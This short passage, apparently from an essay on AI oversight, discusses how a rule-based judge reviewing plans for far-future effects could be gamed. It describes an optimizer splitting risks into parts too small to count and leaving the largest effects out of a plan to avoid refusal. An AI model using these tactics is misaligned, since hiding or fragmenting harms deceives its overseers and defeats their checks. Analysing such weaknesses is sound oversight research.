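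A strict rule might also reject almost everything, because nearly any major policy has some tiny chance of affecting trillions of future people. The judge would then need a rule for which remote effects to ignore, and an optimizer could exploit that rule by dividing risks into parts small enough to ignore. If the judge considers only the effects that a plan mentions, the optimizer can avoid a refusal by leaving out the largest ones.
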